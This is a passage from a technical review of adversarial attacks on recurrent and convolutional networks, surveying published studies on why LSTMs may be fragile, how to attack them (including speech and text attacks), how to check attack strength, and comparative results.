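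Counting linear pieces does not work for LSTMs, because sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere. Researchers could still compare gradients along the line. Until someone does, the linear explanation gives a reason to expect LSTMs to be fragile, but not strong evidence that they are.

### Gradient size and the number of inputs

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) use the same worst-case sum but correct how fast it grows with the number of inputs, n. If an attack can change each input by at most a small amount ε, it can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss's derivatives with respect to the inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues treat this sum as proportional to n, which is right if the average weight size, m, stays the same as n grows. But networks normally start training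 with smaller weights when their units have more inputs, typically about 1/√n in size, so εmn becomes ε√n.

For 784 inputs and a budget of 0.1, the worst case is now 2.8 instead of 7.84, and the typical effect of random signs is 0.1. With four times as many inputs, the worst case doubles to 5.6 while the effect of random signs stays at 0.1.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this growth for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at the start of training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which adds inputs but no information. They trained CNNs with similar structures and the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, while the summed derivatives grew with √n and the networks became more vulnerable.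 Training on PGD-attacked images weakened the growth and, when strong enough, eliminated it.

In another experiment, they attacked CNNs with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. Vulnerability closely followed the average size of the gradient, whichever training method they used. The straight-line estimate therefore worked much better than Sotoudeh and Thakur's results suggest. Differences in the networks and in the size of the changes may explain part of this gap. For an LSTM, then, the estimate is more reliable for small changes than for large ones.

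The proof does not extend to LSTMs. It assumes ReLU units and independent weights in different layers, but an unrolled LSTM uses sigmoid and tanh and reuses the same weights at every step. For the maximum norm, the proof also assumes that every input reaches the output through the same kinds of paths, but in an LSTM an early input passes through many more steps than a late one.

The worst-case sum for a recurrence suggests that vulnerability should grow with sequence length as long as the network retains the added steps, and then level off. A researcher could test this by repeating every sensor reading four times, much as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues copied pixels. An LSTM should become more vulnerable if its forget gates adapt so that its memory covers the same stretch of time. Otherwise, the extra readings should matter less.

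*Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks* (Bečková, 2024) describes a related argument by Gilmer and colleagues that does not use gradients. It links errors under random noise to the distance of the nearest adversarial input. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance D from an input, noise with a standard deviation of σ in every entry moves the input across it with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If noise causes an error 1% of the time, D is 2.33σ.

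The noise has a length of about σ√n, or 28σ for 784 inputs, so the nearest error is 12 times closer than a typical noisy input. For a sound recording of 16,000 samples, it is 54 times closer. Bečková reports that Gilmer and colleagues found almost the same relation in nonlinear classifiers when they estimated the distance with PGD. The argument doesn't depend on convolution, so even a low error rate under noise would be a warning sign for an LSTM that processes long recordings.

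### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0. With labels y of −1 or 1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

A feature f is robustly useful if the average of y · f(x + δ) stays positive when an attacker chooses the change δ to each input, within the budget, to make that product as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds because the training objective measures only how well a feature predicts the label.

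A sequence can contain such a feature. Suppose a vibration sensor takes 1,000 readings, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. The true average is 0.02 in healthy machines and −0.02 in worn ones. The mean of the readings has a standard error of about 0.003, so its sign distinguishes healthy machines from worn ones almost perfectly. But an attacker can reverse the sign for a healthy machine by lowering every reading by just over 0.04, which is less than half the noise's standard deviation. An LSTM that keeps a running total or a CNN that averages over the whole sequence could learn this feature.

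To show that real image data contains such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network gave it a different label, then assigned it that label in a new training set. To a person, every image in the new set looked wrongly labelled. The researchers trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
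|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stricter test. If the rule relabels every cat as a dog, a cat's visible shape predicts "dog" in training, and relying on that shape gives wrong answers on the test images. The network can therefore score well only by using patterns in the small changes. In the random version, a little of the accuracy may come from robust features that the changes also affected.

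Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images so that only the features used by a hardened network remained useful. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy both on clean images and under attack. Fragility therefore depends on the training data as well as the network.

If this explanation is right, an attack on one model should also work on a second model that learned the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images changed to fool one network, a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these images. An LSTM and a CNN trained on the same sequences should therefore share failures to the extent that they learn the same features. An LSTM that forgets too quickly to average 1,000 readings would not learn the fragile feature in the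 vibration example.

The linear explanation also predicts transfer, but for a different reason. Goodfellow and colleagues propose that all ordinary networks resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. When a deep maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and the RBF network. Because both explanations predict transfer, observing it between an LSTM and a CNN would not show which one is right.

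Later work narrows the data explanation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are entangled with robust ones, as when a small pattern occurs along with a visible shape, while others are independent artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged other causes, citing adversarial inputs by Nakkiran that did not transfer to other networks and from which a network could learn nothing useful.

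Bečková describes a case of brittleness that is hard to attribute to faint patterns in the data. Gilmer and colleagues placed two classes of points on two concentric spheres, so the classes differed only in their distance from the centre. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack that stayed on the correct sphere could still find points that the network misclassified.

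The data explanation therefore suggests that if an LSTM learns the same patterns that make CNNs fragile on a dataset, it should be fragile too. All the experiments behind this conclusion used images, and how often an LSTM learns those patterns has to be measured.

### Saturation, forgetting and discrete inputs

One reason these arguments may not carry over to LSTMs is that the sigmoid and tanh flatten at their ends. A gate at 0.95 has a slope of 0.0475, so raising its summed input by 0.1 changes the gate by less than 0.005. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks to operate in such flat regions by adding a penalty that pushed the units away from the steep part of the curve.

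Nayebi and Ganguli reported that, under FGSM on MNIST, a sigmoid network's accuracy rose from 0% to 94.4% and a CNN's from 5.6% to 98.5%. Both were more accurate than versions trained on attacked images. They also reported resistance to iterative attacks. Neither network was recurrent, but if saturation protected them, it might also protect LSTMs.

In a reply published a few weeks later, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained similar networks and attacked them in two ways:

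| Saturated network | Clean accuracy | Under ordinary FGSM | Under stabilised FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, over 98% of the computed derivatives were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every derivative was zero, so FGSM left them unchanged. Brendel and Bethge then reduced the gain, the factor that multiplies each unit's sum before the sigmoid. They used this softened network only to compute the gradient, and tested the resulting images on the saturated network. They didn't have the code for the original networks, so they couldn't show that the attack would break those too.

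A single sigmoid unit shows why the stabilised attack works. If the unit has 784 weights of size 0.1 and a summed input of 2, changing each input by 0.1 can lower the sum by 7.84, which is enough to switch the output from near 1 to near 0. Multiplying all the weights and the offset by 10 raises the sum to 20, and in 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid then rounds to exactly 1 and its slope to 0. The attacker can no longer use the slope to find which way to change each input, but the unit is no harder to fool, because the same changes now lower the sum by 78.4 and still switch the output.

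This is gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines as a network having gradients that are not useful for finding adversarial inputs. The paper treats it as a matter of degree. One sign of it is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.

Saturation from a gate's offset is different, because the offset doesn't enlarge the effect of the inputs. With an offset of 5 and 39 input weights of size 0.1, changing each input by up to 0.1 lowers the sum by at most 0.39 in one step, if the hidden state stays the same. The gate then falls only from 0.993 to 0.990. Although the gate is hard to move, the cell is still vulnerable, because a forget gate at 0.993 gives it a long memory. Small changes to the candidate can add up over 100 steps to about 73 times their size at a single step.

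A recurrent network can also mask gradients without any rounding. The earlier one-number network with W = 1 and U = 2 has a stable state of 0.96. From there, the gradient predicts that an input of −0.6 at every step would lower the state by only about 0.06. Instead, the state falls slowly at first, then faster, and turns negative at step 12. When the input returns to zero, the state settles at −0.96. From the same start, an input of −0.5 at every step would lower the state only to about 0.80. The gradient at the starting point does not reveal the threshold between these two inputs.

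Forgetting offers more genuine protection, because changes to early inputs fade and an attacker has to change recent ones instead. But if the task depends on early inputs, the network must keep its forget gates open to remember them, which also preserves an attacker's changes to them. Forgetting therefore protects mainly against changes to inputs that do not affect the correct answer.

The linear explanation assumes that an attacker can change the input by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with discrete inputs such as text. Goodfellow and colleagues start from changes smaller than a sensor's precision, such as a fraction of one brightness level. An attacker changing text must replace a whole word, which changes all the numbers that represent it and may also change the meaning.

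Worst-case losses can also add up when the inputs are discrete. If a classifier sums a score for each word, an attacker can choose the most damaging permitted substitute at every position. Ten substitutes that each lower the score by 0.3 lower the total by 3. Discrete inputs make the search harder and the gradient less accurate, but they don't rule out a damaging combination.

### Four predictions

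None of these objections gives a strong reason to expect an LSTM with continuous inputs to be safe, but the arguments for fragility rest mostly on experiments with images. Together, the objections and arguments lead to four testable predictions.

1. **Gradient attacks work.** FGSM and PGD, with gradients from backpropagation through time, should reduce an LSTM's accuracy far more than random changes of the same size. If they fail, the researcher has to rule out masking before calling the network robust. Attacks that need no gradients, or that use a softened copy of the network, should then fail too.

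2. **Similar budgets suffice.** An LSTM and a CNN with similar clean accuracy on the same sequences should fail at similar budgets. The prediction is weaker than the others because the proof about gradient size doesn't cover LSTMs. Within one LSTM design, versions with longer memories should fail at smaller budgets when the task combines many weak clues.

3. **Inputs transfer.** Adversarial inputs made for a CNN should fool an LSTM trained on the same data more often than random changes do, and the reverse should also hold. Transfer may well be weaker than between two CNNs, because the two designs may learn different features and some attacks exploit a single set of weights.

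4. **Memory adds failures of its own.** A change to a few steps should sometimes affect outputs long after the input has returned to normal, as it does when the one-number network's stored sign flips. A CNN without a recurrent state cannot fail this way once the changed steps have left its receptive field. Explanations based on images do not cover this risk, so an LSTM could match a CNN under ordinary attacks and still be the more fragile of the two.

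## Attacking a recurrent network and checking the attack

To test whether gradient attacks work on a recurrent network, a researcher decides what the attacker may change, computes the gradient with respect to every input, runs the attack, and checks that it was strong enough. The check matters most when the attack finds no adversarial input, because the attack may have been too weak. A single adversarial input is enough to prove that the network is fragile at that point.

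### What the attacker may change

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues want every evaluation to start with one, because no experiment can disprove a claim of robustness without one. The goal can be narrow. For example, the maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

For a sequence, the attacker's capabilities usually take one of three forms:

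- Every step a little. Each number at each step may move by up to ε. This suits sensor readings and sound. With 100 steps of 39 numbers, the attacker makes 3,900 small changes.
- A few steps freely. The attacker may replace a limited number of steps with any valid input. This suits text, where a step is a word.
- Only steps not yet read. The attacker changes each input just before the network reads it, doesn't know the later inputs, and can't go back. This suits live speech or a live sensor.

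An attacker who has the whole recording can make every change a live attacker can, so no live attack can beat the best attack on the whole recording at the same budget.

The threat model must also include where the change enters the system. Many speech recognisers convert sound into frequency features before the network processes it, so an attacker who can only alter the sound must account for that conversion. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, separates attacks on a sound file from attacks played through a loudspeaker or sent over a phone line. Air, microphones and phone compression can destroy a small change before it reaches the network.

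### The gradient with respect to each input

Backpropagation through time already produces dₜ, the derivative of the loss with respect to each hidden state hₜ. In a plain recurrent network, the derivative for the input at step t follows from it:

∂L/∂xₜ = Wᵀ diag(1 − hₜ²) dₜ

Training sums the gradient contributions from all the time steps, but an attack keeps them separate because each input can change on its own. In an LSTM, xₜ enters three gates and the candidate, so the gradient with respect to xₜ is a sum over those four paths.

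In this example, the one-number network has W = 1, U = 0.5 and b = 0, and its two inputs are 0.4 and −0.1. It assigns the answer "up" the probability σ(4h₂), and "up" is correct. The hidden states are 0.380 and 0.090, so this probability is 0.589 and the network's answer is correct. The derivative of the loss with respect to h₂ is −4 × (1 − 0.589), or −1.645.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.4 | −0.1 |
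| Hidden state | 0.380 | 0.090 |
| Slope of tanh | 0.856 | 0.992 |
| Derivative of loss for the hidden state | −0.816 | −1.645 |
| Derivative of loss for the input | −0.698 | −1.632 |
| Input after FGSM with ε = 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Hidden state after FGSM | 0.291 | −0.054 |

Both derivatives are negative, so FGSM lowers both inputs by 0.1. The probability of "up" drops to 0.446 and the answer flips. If the attacker had moved each input up or down by 0.1 at random, the answer would have flipped one time in four. With a negative U, the two derivatives would have opposite signs, so the attacker would have to move the inputs in opposite directions.

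PGD repeats this calculation, so 20 steps require 20 forward and 20 backward passes through the whole sequence. Abdullah and colleagues warn that unrolling makes the search harder because the gradients can vanish or explode. FGSM can tolerate some of this because it uses only the sign of each derivative, so even a derivative of 10⁻²⁰ moves its input by the full ε. But a derivative that shrinks tenfold per time step rounds to exactly zero after about 45 steps in 32-bit arithmetic, and FGSM then leaves the earlier inputs unchanged. Earlier inputs also stay unchanged if the tester reuses training code that stops the gradient at chunk boundaries, because every input before the last boundary gets a derivative of zero.

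### Replacing words

A network that processes text first looks up each word in a table of word embeddings, which assigns every word a list of numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but the attacker has to swap whole words, so they can use the gradient only as a guide to which words in the table to try.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned this idea into an attack on an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Their dictionary had 10,000 words, each with 128 coordinates, and a further entry for all other words. A final layer averaged the LSTM's outputs over the review before choosing a label. The attack works as follows:

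1. Compute the derivatives of the current label's score with respect to the 128 coordinates of one word.
2. Find the dictionary word whose coordinates differ from the current word's in the directions that should lower the score, counting only signs.
3. Replace the word and run the network again.
4. If the label has not changed, move to another word and repeat.

The search is crude because it compares only the signs of the changes, not their sizes. For a word with three coordinates, all with positive derivatives, a replacement that lowers each coordinate by 3 counts the same as one that lowers each by 0.01, although the gradient predicts the effect of the larger change much less accurately. Good matches are also rare. If the signs were independent coin tosses, the best of 10,000 words would match only about 85 of the 128 directions.

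The LSTM was trained on slightly more than 2,000 reviews. It classified all of them correctly, but only 78.21% of 500 test reviews. Papernot and colleagues attacked 2,000 of the training reviews and made the LSTM misclassify every one. They changed an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words.

The number of words replaced is more informative than the 100% success rate. The attack had no limit on replacements and continued until the label changed, and an attacker who is allowed to replace every word can turn any review into a different one. The average of 9.18 replaced words shows that the network's label depended on a small part of the text, though a better search might have needed fewer. Papernot and colleagues did not report how many random replacements would have had the same effect.

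Their printed example changes "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." A reader would still take this as a negative review, so the network is wrong, but the sentence is no longer grammatical and the new word is a sign of praise. The researchers did not ask people to label the altered reviews, and they left grammar to future work. With nine such replacements in a review of 71 words, the original opinion may no longer be clear.

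The perfect training score also limits what can be concluded from the experiment. The network got every training review right but more than a fifth of new ones wrong, so it had partly memorised its examples and may have relied on words that only happened to match the labels. That would make it easier to fool than a well-trained LSTM. But networks are usually most confident on examples they trained on, which could make their answers on those reviews harder to change. The experiment didn't attack the test reviews, so it can't show which effect was larger.

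*Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*, a Stanford student project by Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon, tested a version of this attack on reviews outside the training set. Their LSTM trained on 25,000 reviews and classified 82.24% of test reviews correctly. They allowed up to 35 changes per review, 14% of the 250-word maximum, and started from the end of each review because an LSTM's memory of earlier words fades. Accuracy fell to 39.86% on a subset that, judging by their table of results, contained 291 reviews, so the weakness is not limited to memorised reviews.

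The altered text often read worse than that of Papernot and colleagues. "This excellent movie made me cry!" became "This excellent tsunga telsim grrr cry". Such changes show that the network gives weight to words that carry no opinion. They threaten spam filters, where nonsense may be good enough for an attacker, but they do not show that an LSTM misclassifies reviews a person would find normal.

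The students also tried a simpler attack that didn't use the LSTM's gradients. They replaced the five words that most strongly supported the correct label according to a word-counting classifier, and accuracy fell to 59.36%. The gradient attack reduced accuracy further, but it could replace seven times as many words, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the gradients helped.

### Steering a whole output sequence

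An attacker chooses a target output for a network that produces a sequence, because there is no single label to change. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a plain recurrent network with ten-step inputs and outputs. They used the Jacobian to find inputs that strongly affected one output step and barely affected the others. They altered the outputs at steps 5 and 8 by making large changes to one value at input step 4 and one at step 6.

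This is weak evidence of brittleness. The researchers built the training data so that each output depended on an input one or two steps earlier, and the attack used the same delays. A network that had learned the task correctly should also respond to large changes in those inputs.

A much stronger demonstration came from Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that converts sound into 50 frames of frequency features per second and passes them to an LSTM. DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which many sequences of characters and blanks reduce to the same phrase. The phrase's probability is the sum over all these alignments:

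Pr(phrase) = sum over alignments of (product of the frame probabilities)

With two frames, the phrase "a" has the alignments "a, a", "a, blank" and "blank, a". If "a" has a probability of 0.6 in each frame and the blank 0.3, the phrase has a probability of 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72. The CTC loss is minus the natural logarithm of that, or 0.33.

Carlini and Wagner used this training loss for the attack. For a recording x and a target phrase p, they searched for a change z that minimised

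‖z‖² + c · CTC(x + z, p)

while keeping the loudest point of z below a limit. Once they found a change that worked, they lowered the limit and searched again until no solution remained. The gradient passed from the loss through the LSTM and the feature conversion back to the raw sound, and each search ran for up to 5,000 iterations.

They took 100 recordings and gave each of them ten wrong target phrases. The attack succeeded on every pair, making the recogniser's output match the target letter for letter. The mean size of the change was −31 dB relative to the recording, so the largest change to any sample was typically about 2.8% of the recording's loudest sample. For 95% of the pairs, the size was between −15 and −45 dB, or 18% and 0.6%. As in the film-review attack, the size of the change is more informative than the success rate when the change has no fixed limit.

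Once a character is correct, the CTC loss still rewards making it more certain, which wastes part of the budget. Carlini and Wagner therefore fixed the alignment found by the first attack and switched to a loss that stops pushing a frame when its target character already has the highest score:

max(highest other score − target score, 0)

(The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order to its own description.) This reduced the mean to −38 dB, but the result was reliable only against a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely character in every frame. Against a beam-search decoder, which compares several alignments, the output often resembled the target without matching it.

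| Attack on DeepSpeech | Mean level of the change | Share of the loudest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen phrase, improved loss, greedy decoder | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Chosen phrase hidden in music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence instead of speech | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Erasing speech was the easiest task. This may explain why Carlini and Wagner found longer recordings easier to attack, since the attacker can silence the unwanted sounds and keep those that fit the target.

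A single FGSM step could make DeepSpeech transcribe a phrase incorrectly, but could not make it output a chosen phrase. The FGSM direction lowered the loss faster than the direction of a known adversarial input near the original recording, but the loss levelled off long before the output became the target phrase. Carlini and Wagner concluded that linearity does not hold for audio, which counts against the linear explanation of adversarial inputs. However, their test does not isolate the LSTM, because the conversion of audio to features is also nonlinear.

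These attacks required full access to the model and about an hour of computing on one graphics card per recording. They also failed when played through the air, and a little random noise could undo them unless the attackers made the change to the recording about 10 dB louder. The experiment therefore shows that an LSTM-based recogniser has adversarial inputs close to ordinary recordings, but not that someone without access to the model could have exploited them in 2018 by playing audio in a room.

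### Changes computed as the input arrives

FGSM and PGD need the whole sequence before they can change its first step. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) removed this requirement by treating the attack as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system. Here the attacker steers the network's hidden state by changing the input.

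They define a score V(h) that falls as the network settles on the correct answer. At each step the attacker applies the change that raises this score fastest:

zₜ = ε · sign((∂hₜ/∂xₜ)ᵀ ∇V)

This requires only the current input and hidden state, but the attacker needs full access to the network to run a copy and know its state at every step.

The method is greedy because it pushes the state in the direction that looks best at the current step. In the two-step example, an attacker using it to get a low final state lowers both inputs, as FGSM does. But if U were −0.5, lowering the first input by 0.1 would raise the final state by about 0.04, which works against the change at the second step. FGSM would raise the first input instead, because its gradient accounts for the later step.

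A second version of the attack pushes the hidden state away from the state it would have without the attack. Deka and colleagues prove that the two states keep moving apart if the network itself enlarges any gap between them. A tanh network can't do this everywhere, because its states stay between −1 and 1. The one-number network with U = 2 enlarges gaps near zero, but near its stable state of 0.96 it shrinks them to about a sixth of their size at each step. The proof therefore covers at most part of a sequence in such a network.

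In one experiment, a plain recurrent network with a hidden state of 56 numbers processed MNIST digits one row of pixels at a time. The attack altered each row without using the rows below it.

| Largest change per pixel | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 61.3% | 29.8% | 12.8% | 10.3% |

Accuracy levels off near 10%, which is what a network would score if it gave the same answer for every digit. An attack that used the correct label well should push accuracy lower, so this one is probably not the strongest possible at the larger budgets.

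Deka and colleagues also attacked a GRU that identified six activities from motion sensors with 93.41% accuracy. Of the recordings the GRU had classified correctly, the attack made it misclassify all those of sitting or standing, 84% to 89% of those of each of the three kinds of walking, and only 21% of those of lying down. Lying down may be harder to disguise because it changes the direction of gravity in the sensor's readings. In one example, changes of at most 0.15 to a recording of someone standing raised the network's probability for "walking" above 99.99%.

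Deka and colleagues tried to preserve meaning when attacking an LSTM on film reviews. They used the language model GPT-2 to generate 20 replacements that fitted the preceding words, and the attack picked one in the direction the calculation suggested. In one negative review, "this film is really bad" became "this film is really fantastic", and the network classified the review as positive with 97.88% confidence. Much of the remaining text was still scathing, but the attack had changed part of the opinion. An altered positive review called the story "extremely flawed". They report these examples without a success rate, so the examples don't show how often an LSTM fails when the meaning stays the same.

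### Was the attack strong enough?

The attacks above succeeded, so their results stand even if a better attack exists. A researcher who reports that a recurrent network resists attack has to show more. Athalye and colleagues list signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues recommend further tests. Applied to a recurrent network, the main ones are these:

| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
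|---|---|---|
| PGD against FGSM | PGD finds at least as many errors | The search is stuck, the step size is wrong, or the gradients mislead |
| Full budget | Every input fails | The attack or its code is faulty, so its results at small budgets mean nothing |
| Rising budget | Errors increase | The attack cannot use the extra room |
| Random restarts | Later restarts add few new errors | The search has not covered the budget, so more restarts are needed |
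| Attack without gradients | It finds fewer errors than PGD | Gradient masking |
| Attack adapted to the defence | It does no better than the standard attacks | The standard attacks overestimated robustness |

Comparing PGD with FGSM can quickly expose a false claim of robustness. Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, kept more accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one FGSM step. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out this warning sign and reports that fixing one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence. The original evaluation had also left out adaptive and gradient-free attacks.

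*Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) uses random restarts because the standard version of one common attack always starts from the unchanged input. If the loss is flat at that input, as it may be in an LSTM with saturated gates, the attack has no gradient to follow, but it may find one from a random starting point.

An attack without gradients can estimate the slope of the loss from the network's outputs or search using only the predicted labels. An attacker can also craft inputs against a substitute model and try them on the target, but this is a poor check for speech recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks almost never transferred between speech recognisers, even when two copies had the same design, training data and initial random seed. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a speech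 network is robust.

Random sampling is the simplest gradient-free search. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. These should not reveal errors that PGD missed. But even a large sample cannot replace an attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if one permitted change in a billion causes an error, a million random tries have less than a 0.1% chance of finding one.

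In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024), an attack on an image network passes these checks. The network's accuracy was 76.31% under one PGD step and 43.65% under 20. Adversarial images made on a substitute network left accuracy at 59.17%, so the white-box attack was stronger. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 brightness levels lowered accuracy to 10.70%, and allowing the full range lowered it to zero. Random sampling found no further errors, but it was the weakest check because it tried only 100 points per image.

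### Adapting the attack

A defence can make standard attacks fail without eliminating adversarial inputs. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were missing, random or unusable. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Thermometer encoding, one of these defences, tested the linear explanation in practice. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so a network can no longer respond linearly to brightness. Combined with training on attacked images, it seemed to keep accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% under attacks with a budget of 0.031. But attack images made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, which should not happen if the white-box attack works properly. The attack by Athalye and colleagues then reduced it to 30%, below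 what the same training achieved without the encoding.

They ran the network unchanged in the forward pass and replaced the step-shaped encoding with a smooth curve in the backward pass. They note that this can also help with networks that are already differentiable. An attacker could treat an LSTM's saturated gates in the same way, much as Brendel and Bethge softened their saturated networks. Carlini and Wagner did something similar with MP3 compression, treating it in the backward pass as if it left the sound unchanged. The resulting attacks survived real compression when the changes were about 15 dB louder.

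If a defence adds random noise, the gradient from a single draw is partly random, so the attacker averages the gradients from several draws. Against a defence that randomly switched off units, averaging ten draws was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%. A third problem is that when a defence runs a long loop before classification, the gradient can vanish or explode as it passes back through the unrolled loop. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by rewriting the input in terms of other variables whose gradients behave well. A recurrent network has this kind of loop even without a defence, so testers should inspect its gradients at early steps before they trust a failed attack.

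An attack can also use an objective based on the hidden and cell states instead of the loss. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) raises the previous hidden state and the current cell state while lowering the current hidden state, which breaks their usual relationship. On DeepSpeech, the paper reports a success rate 10% higher than that of an FGSM-based attack. A network that survives FGSM may therefore fail under an attack designed for its recurrent structure.

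A network can pass the standard checks without being robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise to the network and shows none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. The defence still fails when the attacker averages the gradient over the noise. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) found four other defences that passed the tests even though their robustness had been overestimated. For these defences, one part of the attack's loss dominated the gradient and pointed the search in a poor direction.

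The final score should count an input as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. If one attack fools the network on half of the test sequences and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack but zero under the two combined. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, and ran their attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. On a recurrent network, each iteration requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole sequence, which makes a thorough test slow but does not make the network any harder to fool.

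## Recurrent and convolutional networks under the same attack

The attacks on film reviews, speech and motion sensors show that adversarial inputs can fool recurrent networks, but not whether these networks are more or less fragile than a CNN trained for the same task. Finding out requires attacking both networks on the same data with the same budget. It also helps to check which inputs fool each network, because two networks can fail at the same budget on different inputs.

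### Failing at similar budgets

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained an LSTM and a network they call a CNN to sort network connections into normal traffic and eleven kinds of attack. The input is 30 numbers per connection, such as packet counts and timings. They rescaled every number to a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.01 allows a change of one hundredth of a standard deviation. They ran FGSM and 40-step PGD at three budgets.

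Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, attacked seven network designs with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. In one task, the networks used a 117-second recording of brain activity to tell whether a person's eyes were open or closed. In five others, they forecast the next value of a series from the previous 23.

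Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked text classifiers with a method they named TextFooler. It needs the network's output probabilities but not its gradients:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the probability of the correct label falls. Rank the words by this effect.
2. For the highest-ranked word, list up to 50 near-synonyms and keep those with the same part of speech.
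3. Drop any synonym for which a separate network, trained to compare sentences, gives the new text a low similarity score.
4. If a remaining synonym changes the label, use the one that keeps the meaning closest and stop. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the correct label's probability most and move on to the next word.

The table gives accuracy (%) before and after each attack. For TextFooler, which has no fixed budget, it gives the average share of words changed for the CNN and the LSTM.

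| Study and data | Attack and budget | CNN | LSTM | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues, network traffic | FGSM, 0.01 | 99.1 → 95.5 | 99.4 → 85.0 | The "CNN" has no convolutions and the LSTM only one time step |
| Same | PGD, 0.01 | 99.1 → 85.4 | 99.4 → 68.6 | Same |
| Same | PGD, 0.05 | 99.1 → 45.3 | 99.4 → 49.0 | Same |
| Same | PGD, 0.1 | 99.1 → 28.7 | 99.4 → 29.6 | Same |
| Galib and Bashyal, eye state | FGSM, 0.1 to 0.3 | 77 → 66 | 82 → 59 | Budgets tuned separately for each model |
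| Same | PGD, 0.1 to 0.3 | 77 → 65 | 82 → 62 | Same, and PGD weaker than FGSM on the LSTM |
| Jin and colleagues, film-review sentences | TextFooler, 14.3% and 14.9% of words | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | No limit on the number of changes |
| Same, full film reviews (IMDB) | TextFooler, 3.5% and 5.1% | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | Same |
| Same, business reviews (Yelp) | TextFooler, 8.3% and 10.6% | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | Same |
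| Same, news topics (AG News) | TextFooler, 15.2% and 18.6% | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | Same |
| Same, fake news | TextFooler, 11.0% and 10.1% | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | Same |

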